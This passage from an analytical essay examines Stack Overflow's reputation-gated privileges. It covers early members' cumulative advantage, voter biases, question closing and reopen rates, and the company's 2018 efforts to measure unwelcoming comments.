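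They also answered faster on Stack Exchange, a median of 47 minutes after the question, compared with three hours on r-help. Vasilescu and colleagues attribute this to gamification (points, badges and public rankings). In a survey with 112 valid responses, some of the people who help develop R said that reputation was part of the attraction, and one called it "a nice little incentive".

Because the researchers followed the same people on both systems, the difference in speed can't be due to faster people using one system, but several other explanations remain. Someone who reads the list as a daily digest can hardly reply within 47 minutes, whereas someone browsing Stack Overflow sees new questions as they arrive. The researchers also pooled everyone's answers instead of comparing each person's two speeds, so the busiest people have the most influence on the result. One person wrote about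 a fifth of all the answers from people with accounts in both places.

Slow answers may also be missing from the Stack Exchange figures. Vasilescu and colleagues mention a common belief that members hold back if someone else has already posted a similar solution. An expert who sees a question on r-help after three hours might reply anyway, adding a slow answer to the data. On Stack Overflow, she may find a good answer already there and move on, so her slow answer is never counted in the median. Members could then look faster even if they were no quicker to notice questions or write answers.

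The points that encourage quick answers may also encourage careless ones. Members call this the "fastest gun in the West" problem, because they believe that the earliest of several similar answers usually gets the most votes. Acceptance by the asker is also an imperfect measure of quality. Matthews (2014), in *Knowledge fixation and accretion*, analysed Stack Overflow's full public data and found that an answer's timing strongly predicts whether the asker will accept it.

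The study contains only hints about which system gave better answers. More than half of the survey's respondents were satisfied with what they found in mailing list archives. One R user got detailed answers on Stack Overflow but still felt there was "much more wisdom on the subject" on the mailing list. Others said they had moved to the question-and-answer sites because they had an easier interface, were friendlier or appeared more prominently in search results, though a site can have these advantages without making members earn the power to close questions.

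### Separating the powers from everything else

Stack Overflow differed from Yahoo Answers and r-help in too many ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of gating. Its members voted answers up and down, it covered programming, and it turned away questions that were too broad or mainly asked for opinions. It also attracted many experts.

*So Fast so Good*, a study of several question-and-answer sites, found that answer quality and speed tend to vary with the type of question. A site that turns away requests for opinions could therefore change its average answer quality by changing the mix of questions it answers.

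Rules about what people may ask are partly tied to gating, because somebody has to enforce them. On Stack Overflow, the enforcers were largely curators who qualified by reputation. But paid staff, elected moderators, or ordinary members with no points requirement could enforce the same rules. Even if the rules improved the answers, that wouldn't show that choosing the enforcers by reputation helped.

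Posnett and colleagues, as cited by Vasilescu and colleagues, found that experts on Stack Exchange give good answers as soon as they join and don't improve with time on the site. If so, the site succeeded mainly by attracting people who already knew a lot. The prospect of gaining privileges may have helped attract them, but so may the points, the site's appearance in search results and the presence of other experts.

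There is better, though mixed, evidence that a track record can identify good answerers. This is a more modest claim than that good answerers should have power over other people's questions. *Measuring the effectiveness of answers in Yahoo! Answers* examined 1,459 answers to 464 questions on a site where points gave users little power over others. Answerers with a good record generally wrote more detailed, higher-quality answers, though novices wrote more readable ones and replied sooner to some types of question. Shachaf cites an earlier study by Blooma, Chua and Goh in which an answerer's reputation did not significantly predict answer quality.

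A proper test of gating would change only who holds the powers. The company could, for example, lower the requirement for close votes from 3,000 points to 1,500 on a random half of its sites, while keeping the voting, scope and points rules the same everywhere. Experts who didn't know which site an answer came from would judge samples from before and after the change.

Suppose the share of questions with a correct answer rose from 60% to 66% on the sites with the lower requirement, and from 60% to 63% on the others. The best estimate of the effect would be 3 percentage points, because the other sites improved by 3 points with no change to their requirement. The samples would have to include questions that curators later closed or deleted. Otherwise, a site could raise its score by removing questions that nobody had answered well.

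When a Stack Exchange site leaves public beta, its reputation thresholds rise while its subject and most of its users stay the same, which creates a rougher version of this experiment. Researchers could compare answers from before and after that date with those on similar sites still in beta.

A site probably leaves beta when it is already doing well, so its answers might have kept improving even if the reputation thresholds had stayed the same. Several thresholds also rise at once, so comparing answers before and after beta could measure their combined effect, but it would be hard to attribute that effect to any one privilege.

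None of the studies above used a change of this kind. The company's 2019 trial of three close votes did change a rule on Stack Overflow itself, but it didn't change how many points curators needed or measure the quality of answers. The opening of voting in 2025 changed who could take part, but by then programmers could ask AI systems instead.

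## From 2009: Early members accumulate reputation

The privilege ladder gave lasting powers to users who collected enough points, and the people who joined first have had the longest time to collect them. In January 2009, a few months after Stack Overflow opened, Jon Skeet could already keep earning points from his old answers without writing new ones.

A head start does little harm if later members can earn reputation in the same way and just as quickly. But Stack Overflow could also give early members a cumulative advantage, because old answers keep earning votes, early members got to the common questions first, the fastest answer tends to win, or voters favour people who already have high scores.

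### The same work, ten years apart

Ruth and Omar are equally good programmers. Each posts *a* answers a year for two years, and each answer earns *v* upvotes a year for as long as it stays on the site. Ruth stopped posting ten years ago, while Omar started two years ago.

Omar has written 2*a* answers. The oldest is two years old and the newest was just posted, so their average age is one year. They have earned 2*va* upvotes, or 20*va* points at 10 points each. Ruth also had 20*va* points when she stopped. In the ten years since, her answers have earned 2*va* upvotes a year, adding 200*va* points. She now has 220*va* points to his 20*va*, 11 times as many for the same number of answers.

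If each of them wrote 100 answers a year, and each answer earned one upvote every two years, Ruth would have 11,000 points and Omar 1,000. She could vote to close questions and to delete closed ones, and he could do neither. (The example leaves out accepted answers, downvotes and the daily cap.)

Ruth and Omar each have 200 answers on the site, so each gains 1,000 points a year even without writing more, and her lead stays the same size. In ten years she will have 21,000 points, less than twice his 11,000. He will also reach 3,000 points four years after joining, as she did. On these assumptions, old answers explain a large gap in points, but they don't make Omar wait longer than Ruth did for the same powers.

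Votes probably don't arrive at a constant rate, though, because software changes and fewer people need answers about outdated versions. The table shows what happens if each answer starts by earning votes at a rate of *v* a year and the rate then halves at regular intervals.

| Votes per answer | Ruth's points | Omar's points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay constant | 220*va* | 20*va* | 11 to 1 |
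| Halve every five years | 113*va* | 18*va* | 6.2 to 1 |
| Halve every two years | 56*va* | 16*va* | 3.5 to 1 |
| Halve every year | 29*va* | 13*va* | 2.2 to 1 |

Ruth stays ahead in every row because Omar's answers haven't yet earned all the points they will. But if the votes an answer receives halve every year, her 200 answers never bring her more than about 1,450 points, so she would have to write more answers to gain the power to close questions.

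The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction, with early answers earning more votes per year than late ones. Suppose each answer earns votes at a constant rate, but Omar's answers earn only a third as many as Ruth's because she answered the most common questions. He would then have 333 points after two years and gain 333 a year after that. He would need ten years to reach 3,000, compared with her four, and the gap between them would widen every year, leaving early members entrenched.

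### The common questions

Early answers probably do earn more reputation. The first person to explain how to return an array from a function in C could expect votes from many of the programmers who later had the same problem. A later answer to the same question starts with a score of zero, below the answers that already have votes.

If curators close later copies of a question as duplicates, new votes go to the people who answered first, and nobody can earn points by answering the copies.

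Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, treat popular questions as a source of reputation for answerers, because these questions attract more potential voters. They cite Anderson and colleagues' study of Stack Overflow, *Discovering value from community activity on focused question answering sites* (2012), for the link between an answerer's reputation and the views, comments and answers a question receives.

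However, people who joined after 2008 can gain this advantage too, because every new programming language or tool brings common questions that they can be the first to answer. Bosu and colleagues' *Building reputation in StackOverflow* (2013) lists several ways to gain points quickly that are open to newcomers, including answering questions in tags with fewer experts, covering diverse subjects, and being active at off-peak hours.

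Under the 2010 rules, an ordinary member needed about 110 answers to reach 3,000 points. That was a reasonable goal when members asked 200,000 questions a month, but it is much harder now that they ask far fewer.

### How a quick answer pulls ahead

Bosu and colleagues also recommend answering promptly and, if possible, first. An early answer has an advantage even if voters choose at random. Suppose ten voters visit a question, one every hour. The first answer is there from the start, and the second appears after five hours. The first five votes go to the first answer, and the other five split evenly on average, so the first answer averages 7.5 votes and the second 2.5.

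*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) used a simulation of this kind to study mental health groups on Reddit. The simulated voters arrived evenly over time and chose at random from the comments already there. Real voters favoured early comments even more strongly than the simulated ones. The earliest comments weren't especially good, and bots may have written a significant number of them, so the extra votes probably weren't a reward for quality. However, voters in a support group may behave differently from programmers who can test an answer.

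On Stack Overflow, a quick answer can also win the asker's acceptance. *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (2019) describes the accepted answer as often the fastest of several good-enough ones. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) found that speed and the answerer's reputation were among the strongest markers of acceptance for Java and JavaScript questions, and that the votes an answer had received made no difference. The link with reputation is hard to interpret, because having an answer accepted also raises the answerer's reputation.

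Acceptance then seems to attract votes. Voters on Stack Exchange tend to favour the answers that askers later accept, but *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found that they favour an answer even more after it is accepted, especially when a question has many answers. The answer is no better than before, so voters are probably responding to the acceptance mark. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) reports that Gantayat and colleagues (2015) found a similar effect on Stack Overflow, where members voted for an accepted answer over alternatives that had a similar or higher score before the acceptance.

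These votes usually move the answer up the page, where more readers see it. Dev and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an answer's early votes from the effect of its position, which is difficult because the default order depends on votes. They used the answer's timing to estimate both effects and found that each significantly changed later voting. Simpler statistical methods had overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of about two and understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9.

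A new member can also benefit from posting the fastest answer. Early members had fewer competitors, and practice may have made them quicker. But speed mainly favours people who watch the site for new questions, regardless of when they joined. It gives early members a lasting advantage only if their higher scores also help them compete to answer later questions.

### Do voters favour high scorers?

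*Stackoverflow social dynamics* (2008), a blog post from Stack Overflow's first months, noted that a member's points appeared next to their name everywhere on the site, and called this "a powerful motivator". If seeing the score also sways voters, members with high scores will gain more points than equally good members with low ones.

Skilled programmers probably write better answers and have higher scores, so the fact that high scorers get more votes doesn't show that reputation itself attracts votes. To address this, Dev and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that changes a person's reputation but should not otherwise affect the votes for their next answer. They chose the popularity of the questions the person had answered before.

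If one of two equally skilled members answers questions viewed by 50,000 people and the other answers questions viewed by 500, the first will have a higher score, largely by luck. If her next answer gets more votes than his on an equally popular question, her higher standing is probably the reason.

Dev and colleagues applied this method to about 1.9 million answers on three Stack Exchange sites, which cover English usage, mathematics and general computing. A member's reputation had only a small effect on the scores their answers received. The estimates for the English site imply that an answer that scored 4 would have scored about 5 if the member who wrote it had ten times as many points.

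Badges, which the site awards for reaching set standards, mattered more. Even the lowest estimate for the English site implies that a first gold badge, the rarest type, would raise an answer's score from 4 to about 5.5. Gold badges had two to three times the effect of silver or bronze ones, and twice as much effect on the English site as on the mathematics site. Dev and colleagues warn that badges may put newcomers at a significant disadvantage, and suggest hiding such signals until people have voted.

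The method depends on the untestable assumption that having answered popular questions is unrelated to a member's ability. That might be wrong if the people who recognise a promising question also write better answers. Dev and colleagues also left out Stack Overflow because it is so much larger than the other sites. Still, their study is the best evidence here that status itself attracts votes, and it suggests that the reputation score beside a member's name is one of the weaker influences.

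### How unequal the scores are

Reputation on Stack Overflow is highly concentrated, though the degree varies by tag. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) measured what share of the reputation in each tag went to the top 10% of its users. The share was nearly 90% for the language C++ and 77% for ajax, a technique for updating web pages. The average user in the top 10% therefore had roughly 80 times as many points from C++ as the average user outside it, and about 30 times as many from ajax. Concentration was also high for Python and Java, but low for Arduino, a small electronics board, and Unity, a tool for making games.

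*Senior Programmers* (2017), a comparison of older and younger users, reports that only around half of users had more than one point, the score everyone starts with. The younger users averaged 645 points, with a standard deviation of 5,630, because a few very high scores raised the average far above the typical member's score.

Much of this inequality exists because most people hardly take part. *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A portals* (2019) cites a study of 63,863 questions by Wang and colleagues, in which only 7.8% of users had answered more than five questions. Someone who signs up, asks one question and leaves will have few points under any system that rewards contributions.

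The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In *Sustainability of Stack Exchange Q&A communities* (2022), the coefficient for reputation was above 0.5 in every community throughout the first six months, whether the site survived or closed. The study calculated its own measure of reputation from members' interactions, so these values don't describe the points that unlock privileges. Still, high inequality can appear long before old answers have had time to build up much of an advantage.

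Activity can also become concentrated without a privilege ladder. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that as communities grow on Reddit, where points don't grant powers comparable to closing another user's question, a smaller proportion of users accounts for most of the comments.

High concentration of reputation is weak evidence of cumulative advantage, because it would also arise if a few people did most of the work. A better test would compare how long members who joined in different years took to reach 3,000 points for similar work.

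### Points, privileges and close votes

Early members can hold most of the points without holding most of the power. Take a site with 1,000 members, of whom ten have 100,000 points each, ninety have 4,000 each and the rest have 50 each. The top ten hold 71% of all the points. But a hundred members have enough points to vote to close questions, so the top ten are only a tenth of those who can. They might also leave all the closing to twenty of the other ninety.

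The figures on concentration don't divide the members with 3,000 points by the year they joined, so they can't show whether early members hold a disproportionate share of the closing privileges. Ruth and Omar's example suggests that they probably do, since many early members will have passed the threshold just by waiting. But many other early members will have left before earning 3,000 points, and large numbers of people joined later, so early members could still be a minority of those who can close questions.

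Members may also not use the privileges they hold. Ruth can vote to close questions, but if she stopped visiting the site when she stopped posting, she has no influence over what happens to Omar's questions. Members who joined early and still vote matter most, and their share of the close votes could be much larger or smaller than their share of the points.

An analysis published in April by Stack Overflow (2009) found that most ordinary votes came from people with low reputation, because there were so many of them. But individual members cast votes roughly in proportion to their reputation. If close votes followed the same pattern, the members with the highest reputation would cast far more of them per person than other members. However, upvoting requires only 15 points, so ordinary voters outnumber curators, which can't happen with closing.

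The company's 2019 trial of three close votes showed that only a very small group closed and reopened questions. Power was therefore concentrated, but the trial didn't show whether the group's members were veterans from 2008 or enthusiasts who had joined a few years before the trial.

### Effort before and after a threshold

Early members' powers would be easier to justify if those members kept contributing after earning them. But people might work hard to reach a privilege threshold and then contribute less.

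Goes, Guo and Lin (2016), in *Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?*, compared how much people contributed before and after they reached each rank on a site that awards higher status for more points. They describe the site only as a large online knowledge exchange, so it may differ from Stack Overflow in important ways, such as whether higher status gave users power over other people's posts.

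The *Online Companion for Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?* reports that users in the main analysis increased their effort as they approached a rank. This suggests that part of their effort was aimed at earning the rank, and they have no reason to continue that part once the rank is secure. The prospect of the next rank might motivate them instead, but Stack Overflow members have fewer privileges left to earn as they advance, and eventually none.

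Goes and colleagues also counted the points that users could expect from questions they had already answered, because people may take these into account when deciding how hard to work. Such points would matter even more on Stack Overflow. Somebody with 2,800 points and a few hundred old answers can reach 3,000 by waiting, while a newcomer with the same score and fewer answers may have to write more, so the threshold motivates long-standing members less.

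Evidence from Stack Overflow also suggests that people contribute less once points have served their purpose. *A Study of Stack Overflow Careers* (2015) quotes results from Lei Xu and colleagues, who found that users did 25% less of the activity that earns reputation after starting a new job. Because a new job may leave less time for everything, the researchers also looked at activity that doesn't earn reputation. They concluded that career concerns were an important reason for contributing.

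Those users kept all the points and privileges they had earned while job hunting. A member who had passed 3,000 points kept the full power to close questions while answering fewer of them. This is at least a mild case of power outlasting contribution, though some members may answer less because they spend more time editing and closing questions, which earns little or no reputation.

### Whether long service shows skill

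Defenders of the system can argue that a site should trust people with a long record of useful answers. Ruth's 11,000 points come from 1,100 upvotes on her answers, while Omar has only 100 upvotes. Even if he is just as good, there is more evidence that she is good.

But after some point, more votes add little useful evidence. If a hundred votes are enough to show that Omar is competent, another thousand for Ruth make little difference to whether either of them should be trusted. A site could compare their skill by votes per answer per year, on which they are equal. Their total scores mainly reflect how long each has had answers on the site.

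Votes seem to partly reflect skill. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) found that when people answered within 24 hours of the question, those with more expertise in the subject got more upvotes and were more likely to have the top answer. For later answers, expertise had no significant effect in three of four statistical models, perhaps because anyone can look things up given a day.

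High scorers also write many of the answers. Movshovitz-Attias, Steenkiste and Faloutsos (2013), in *Analysis of the Reputation System and User Contributions*, studied a Stack Overflow dataset with 3.5 million questions and stressed that a small number of experts provide a significant share of the helpful answers. *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis* summarises their result as showing that users with high reputation write most answers. If the people with the most power also write most of the answers, it is harder to argue that they have more power than they deserve. The argument is partly circular, though, because people get high scores by writing lots of answers. It also relies on past answers, and someone who wrote a thousand by 2012 might have written none since.

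Some members get points dishonestly. For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues read 1,697 posts from the meta sites and identified six kinds of cheating. The most common was the voting ring, in which friends repeatedly upvote each other's posts. Other members misused bounties, for example by awarding one to a friend who had copied someone else's answer.

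The researchers then wrote programs to find suspicious groups and sudden jumps in reputation. Stack Overflow had already taken points away from around 60–80% of the users the programs flagged. This doesn't measure how common cheating is overall, and it is weak evidence against early members in particular. A voting ring is more useful to a newcomer who wants to catch up quickly than to someone like Ruth, whose old answers earn points anyway.

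Posnett and colleagues' finding that experts don't improve with time on the site is a more serious problem for the defence. If that is right, an expert who joined in 2020 was as good on her first day as she would be ten years later, but she had to start with one point and wait for votes.

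## 2011–2018: Question closing and the treatment of newcomers

Suppose the student who asked how to return an array comes back an hour later. Curators have closed her question as a duplicate, and a commenter has told her to read a book before wasting people's time. She follows the link to the older question and finds that it is about C++, where the usual answer is different.

She has good reason to complain about the rude comment, which anyone with 50 points could have written. The closure was also wrong, because the older answer doesn't solve her problem. Even if the closure had been right and everyone had been polite, she might still have found it harsh.

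People who call Stack Overflow hostile often treat these complaints as one problem, but each needs a different remedy. Deleting the comment wouldn't reopen the student's question, and a kinder notice wouldn't make the older answer fit it.

### The 2013 overhaul of closing

Stack Overflow worried about how users treated each other long before it admitted to a serious problem. In July 2012 it ran a campaign called the Summer of Love, which included research on comments, as the title of its *Week 2 of the Summer of Love* (2012) indicates. In June 2013 it turned to question closing.

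Stack Overflow's *The War of the Closes* (2013) concedes that having a question closed "feels like a personal attack". Curators had been able to choose from five reasons, including "not constructive" and "not a real question". For example, someone who asked which router to buy was told that the question was likely to provoke arguments and polling. The company had meant the wording to be polite, but it now thought that askers found it insulting and couldn't tell what to fix.

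New reasons for closing a question, such as "too broad", "unclear what you're asking" and "primarily opinion based", came with a sentence or two of explanation. Each site could also list the kinds of question it considered off-topic, such as recipe requests on the cooking site. Curators could now mark a question as a duplicate only if the older question had an answer.

The company also changed what happened after a question was closed. It had always hoped that askers would improve their closed questions and that curators would then reopen them, but it admitted that this "almost never happened" because nobody could tell when an asker had made an improvement. Askers had needed to flag their own questions or plead for them on the meta site. Now a newly closed question would carry the label "on hold", which sounded less final, for its first five days. If the asker edited it in that time, the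 software would put it in a review queue for members with enough reputation to look at.

None of this changed who could close a question or how many votes it took, and the company insisted it wasn't lowering its standards. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, moderation became much more efficient in 2014, and curators closed more questions faster. The number of new questions began to fall at about the same time, though that alone doesn't show closing was the cause.

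Members with a gold badge for a tag, which they earn by writing many well-received answers on that subject, also gained the power to close a question with that tag as a duplicate with a single vote. This partly addresses the objection that curators judge questions on subjects they don't know. It also brings back the one-person closing that Atwood had abandoned in 2008, but only for duplicates.

### How often closed questions reopened

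Closed questions rarely reopened on Programmers, a sister site for broader questions about software development, although defenders of closing call it temporary. The most detailed figures are for this site. Its members had used public data to estimate that about 8.5% of closed questions reopened. In *What's the reopen rate for closed questions on Programmers* (2014), Shog9, a company employee who could also see deleted posts, corrected the rate to just over 3% for the site's whole history and about 2% for the previous year, which the table covers.

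| Reason for closing | Questions closed | Edited afterwards | Reopened | Reopened, among those edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 6,257 | 6.5% | 1.6% | 11.8% |
| Too broad | 1,761 | 10.5% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Primarily opinion-based | 1,598 | 11.7% | 3.3% | 15.5% |
| Unclear what you're asking | 1,494 | 17.2% | 3.5% | 14.8% |
| Duplicate | 713 | 6.9% | 3.1% | 20.4% |

Of every 100 questions that curators closed, about nine were edited and two had so far been reopened.

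About 13% of edited questions were reopened, compared with 1% of the rest. But people probably edit the questions most worth saving, so editing may have helped less than these figures suggest. Most edited questions still stayed closed, either because the edits hadn't fixed the problem or because too few curators took a second look.

The figures also allow a rough check on the 2013 overhaul, because the whole year came after it. Subtracting that year's closures from the site's lifetime total leaves 22,743 earlier ones.

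| | Before August 2013 | The following year |
|---|---|---|
| Closed questions that received an edit | 14.5% | 9.2% |
| Closed questions that reopened | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Edited questions that reopened | 12.3% | 12.9% |

The share of closed questions that were edited fell, which suggests that the new label did not persuade more people to improve their questions. The review queue did not noticeably improve an edited question's chances of being reopened. The overhaul could still have helped a little without this showing in the figures, because people had had longer to edit and reopen the older questions, and the new ones may have been worse.

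Programmers was unusually strict. One member calculated that 67% of the year's questions ended up closed or deleted, and Shog9 thought the true figure was only slightly lower. That rate can't be applied to Stack Overflow, which accepted a different range of questions. But Shog9 said the reopening figures mostly matched what he had seen on Stack Overflow, except that duplicates and opinion-based questions were slightly more likely to be reopened on Programmers.

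### Wrong closures

A low number of reopened questions could mean that curators were nearly always right, but it could equally mean that nobody checked, because a wrongly closed question stays closed unless someone looks at it again. Finding the error rate requires taking a sample of closed questions and judging whether each closure was correct.

Before the 2013 overhaul of the closing reasons, staff and moderators reviewed a sample of questions closed for two of the old reasons. Curators could close a question as "too localized" if it would help only people in one small area or situation, or as "general reference" if a single search in a standard reference work would answer it. Stack Overflow reports that a "huge percentage" of the closures in the sample were mistakes, but doesn't give a number. Askers particularly risked closure if they mentioned a place, even one where a couple of billion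 people might live.

These were the two least used reasons, so the result is weak evidence of how often curators misused the common ones. It shows that people with thousands of points could repeatedly misapply a badly written rule. The company responded by removing the two reasons but kept the 3,000-point requirement.

Yihui Xie, the blogger who had proposed barring people from closing questions on subjects they had never answered, left Stack Overflow in May 2026 after more than 15 years. In *Bye Stack Overflow*, Xie (2026) describes a question that members closed and then deleted, although a user needed help and a maintainer of the software was willing to share a solution. One of those who closed it asked what reopening it would achieve, since that wouldn't fix the bug any further.

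If Xie's account is right, the closure kept a good answer from the person who needed it. The curator seems to have considered whether the question would still be useful once somebody had dealt with the bug, while Xie cared about the two people who wanted to talk to each other. The account is one side of one dispute, but it shows that closing a question could drive away an experienced member who was trying to help, as well as beginners.

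### The same closure from both sides

In *Stack Overflow Culture*, Jon Skeet (2018) gives an imagined example of a correct and polite closure that still leaves the asker angry. Someone asks why a random number generator keeps producing the same numbers. Skeet can guess that the program creates several generators in quick succession and each takes its starting value from the same clock reading. But he doesn't want to mark the question as a duplicate until he has seen the code, so he asks for it.

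After the asker spends ten minutes preparing a proper example, Skeet closes the question as a duplicate. Skeet thinks the asker now has an answer and has learned that clear questions get answers faster. The asker may think Skeet knew the answer from the start, demanded extra work before revealing it, and then closed the question anyway. Skeet expects some askers to conclude that the site is full of "traffic cop" moderators who only care about power.

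Skeet attributes this to the conflict between helping the asker quickly and building a lasting library. He thinks good manners would reduce the conflict but not fully remove it. He proposes a covenant under which answerers would suggest specific improvements and assume good faith, and askers would research and narrow down their problem before asking.

Skeet accepts that some regular members are rude, but he thinks he has seen more rudeness from askers who were told to provide more information. He says casual readers wouldn't know this because those questions are usually closed and deleted. His impression may be unusual, since he was the site's highest scorer and other members may have hesitated to be rude in front of him. Still, deletion would tend to hide bad behaviour by askers more than bad behaviour by curators.

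### Hanlon's admission and the replies

A month later, the company's Jay Hanlon publicly accepted much of the criticism in *Stack Overflow Isn't Very Welcoming. It's Time for That to Change* (2018), writing that too many people experience the site as hostile or elitist, especially newer programmers, women and people of color.

He blamed the company. It had trained members to tell others what they were doing wrong, he wrote, but hadn't shown newcomers how to do it right. It had failed to give regular members decent tools for reviewing posts, and it had sent mixed messages about whether the site was for experts or for anyone who codes. Making the site more inclusive had ranked about third among the company's priorities, which in practice meant it got almost no resources.

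Hanlon's evidence was that many developers had told the company they felt unwelcome. He argued that nobody needs to investigate a feeling further once a person has reported it. These reports are reasonable evidence that people felt unwelcome, but they don't show why, or which features of the site to change.

The experiences he listed mostly involved comments, unexplained downvotes, and members scolding one another for answering poor questions. Members need at most 125 points to do any of these things. He promised to remove unkind comments, make the code of conduct more prominent and build a better form for asking questions. He also wanted members to stop punishing people for failing to find a duplicate. But he proposed no change to who could close questions.

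Atwood, who had left the company by then, wrote on Twitter that day that a system with downvotes and duplicate closures would never seem truly welcoming, and shouldn't. Hanlon had called the choice between quality and kindness a false one. They may disagree less than they seem to, because a member can close a question kindly, as Hanlon wanted, and still be refusing the asker, which was Atwood's point.

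Xie wanted to applaud Hanlon's post for five minutes. But he thought the software itself pushed members in the wrong direction, as the title of his reply suggests, *Make the Right / Positive Things Easier to Do than Wrong / Negative Things*. On that view, a new code of conduct would do little while downvoting and closing remained much easier than helping.

Curators replied that they faced too many unclear questions and had poor tools for handling them. The number of questions alone makes this plausible. In early 2014, users asked about 6,900 questions a day. If one in ten needed closing and each closure took five votes, curators would have had to cast about 3,450 close votes a day, and also read many questions that turned out to be fine. At that pace, they would have had little time to write each asker a helpful explanation.

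Hanlon had already granted part of this, saying that experienced members had been asking the company for years to help newcomers write better questions. Yet Stack Overflow's *Building community inclusivity* (2019) reports that many of those members still felt called out as unfriendly when they were only trying to help, while newer users found the site scary and feared judgement. The notice on a closed question added to that fear by naming the people who had voted to close it, who were often experienced and respected engineers.

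### How many comments were unwelcoming?

After Hanlon's post, the company tried to measure the problem, starting with comments. In Stack Overflow's *Welcome Wagon* (2018), 57 employees rated 3,992 comments from the site as fine, unwelcoming or abusive. By majority vote, 7.4% were unwelcoming and 0.3% were abusive. In typical unwelcoming comments, people called an error self-explanatory or told the asker to stop wasting their time.

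The method probably pushed these percentages up, because a tie went to the worse rating. Each comment received only 3.4 ratings on average, so ties must have been fairly common. The employees also disagreed a lot. Four found nothing unwelcoming, while three objected to more than a fifth of what they read. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.39, and social scientists usually want about 0.8.

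That autumn the company asked for comment ratings from moderators, ordinary registered users, and people who had offered to help make the site more welcoming. It published the results in December in a second post, also called *Welcome Wagon* (2018). This time 525 people rated 40,358 comments, and the median participant found 3.5% unwelcoming, compared with 6.5% for the median employee.

The people who had volunteered to make the site more welcoming objected to the fewest comments. The company suggested that people become more sensitive to unwelcoming comments as they get more involved with the site. Employees had also spent months hearing complaints about comments, so they may have been looking harder for problems.

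Neither group was made up of the people who had received the comments. A remark that seems brisk to a bystander may feel much worse to someone who receives it on their first question. Some members also objected that the sample left out comments that moderators had already deleted, which presumably included many of the worst.

If a newcomer's question got five comments and unwelcoming comments were spread randomly across questions, she would have a 16% chance of receiving at least one at the 3.5% rate and a 32% chance at the employees' 7.4% rate. In practice, unwelcoming comments probably cluster on questions that irritate people, so most newcomers would receive none and a few would receive several.

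Stack Overflow estimated that a developer who visits once or twice a week would see one to three unwelcoming comments a month. The estimate used the employees' figure, and using the wider group's ratings instead would roughly halve it.

### Who could report a rude comment

Members had reported far fewer comments than the ratings would suggest. *The Unfriendly Robot*, by two company developers (Punyon and Montrose 2020), found that moderators had upheld complaints about 0.105% of 83.6 million older comments. The median outside rater's figure was 33 times as high.

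Part of the gap must exist because the raters were told to look for unfriendliness, while visitors to the site were busy with programming problems. But Punyon and Montrose suspected that members were also not reporting comments that moderators would have removed, so they trained a program to find such comments.

A program was trained to distinguish the comments that members had reported as offensive from an equal number of random ones. It then reported comments to moderators, who made the final decision. The second version, introduced in September 2019, reported 35,341 comments. Moderators agreed with 73% of its reports, compared with 64% of those from human members over the same period.

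Together, the program and the members found that 0.78% of comments deserved removal, more than seven times the old figure. This is good evidence that members had been missing many comments that moderators considered unacceptable. The figure is an imprecise measure of unfriendliness, because moderators sometimes removed comments for other reasons and a program trained on old complaints may miss kinds of rudeness that nobody used to report.

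The reputation requirements may have contributed. Members need 15 points to report a comment, so under the rules of 2018 the student would have needed three upvotes on her question before she could report the rude comment under it. If the people most likely to receive such comments can't report them, moderators have to rely on bystanders, who may not notice or care. Punyon and Montrose mention the requirement but don't estimate how many reports it prevented.

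### Whether high-reputation members behave worse

In *Analyses of User Behavior and Social Incentives in Q&A Communities*, a doctoral thesis at Kyoto University, Vargo sorted the comments that members left on bad questions into types and compared the types with the votes they received and the commenters' reputation. This was close to a test of whether the power to close questions made members hostile, since members with more reputation might then be expected to leave worse comments.

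Comments containing unconstructive criticism were both the most frequent and the most popular. Members with higher reputation didn't leave more socially desirable comments than others. Vargo concludes that reputation is of limited use for predicting good behaviour outside asking, answering and editing.

This result supports neither side. If reputation measured how far a member could be trusted to deal with other people, as the site's first list of frequently asked questions implied, high scorers should have been noticeably more constructive. They were not, but the result doesn't show that they were less constructive either, so it doesn't support the idea that members become nastier as they gain power.

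Comparing different people can't show whether that idea is right. The rudest beginners might get discouraged and leave before earning many points, which would make high scorers look kinder on average, whatever effect reputation had on them. A better test would compare the same members' comments before and after they reached 3,000 points.

Stack Overflow found no clear relationship between a rater's reputation and how many comments they called unwelcoming. So high-reputation users could recognise an unfriendly comment as well as anyone else. But the comparison didn't consider the reputation of the people who wrote the comments, so it doesn't show whether high-reputation users wrote more of the unfriendly ones.

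Vargo also looked at who edited questions that didn't meet the site's standards. Early edits came from high-reputation members who had neither asked nor answered the question, and he infers that they were trying to save it. Experienced members therefore did much of the rescuing as well as the closing. This is evidence against the view that insiders simply want newcomers gone, though they may have rescued only the questions that interested them.

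### A better form for asking questions

By June 2018, the company had a prototype of the form Hanlon had promised, according to Stack Overflow's *Rolling out the Welcome Wagon* (2018). The prototype guided people through asking a question step by step. Hanlon had planned to ask separately what the person wanted to happen, what actually happened, which short piece of code reproduced the problem, and what they had tried.

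Punyon and Montrose report an analysis by their colleague Julia Silge, in which questions written with the form attracted 5% fewer comments and 20% fewer unfriendly ones. Suppose a set of questions would have drawn 1,000 comments on the old page, 35 of them unfriendly. With the form, they would draw 950, 28 of them unfriendly, and the unfriendly share would fall from 3.5% to about 2.9%.

The comments improved with the form even though it did not change anyone's powers, which supports the curators' argument that unclear questions provoke some of the hostility. But most of the unfriendly comments remained, so better questions solved only part of the problem, and commenters can choose to be polite even about a bad question.

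The form might have reduced rude comments partly by discouraging people from asking. If those with the vaguest questions gave up halfway through, commenters would have had less to be rude about, but the people who gave up would have got no help. To check this, the company would need to count how many people started a question on each page and how many of them eventually got an answer. It would also need to know whether curators closed fewer of the questions, because fewer rude comments would be little help to someone whose question was still closed.

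### Why reviewers turn down newcomers' edits

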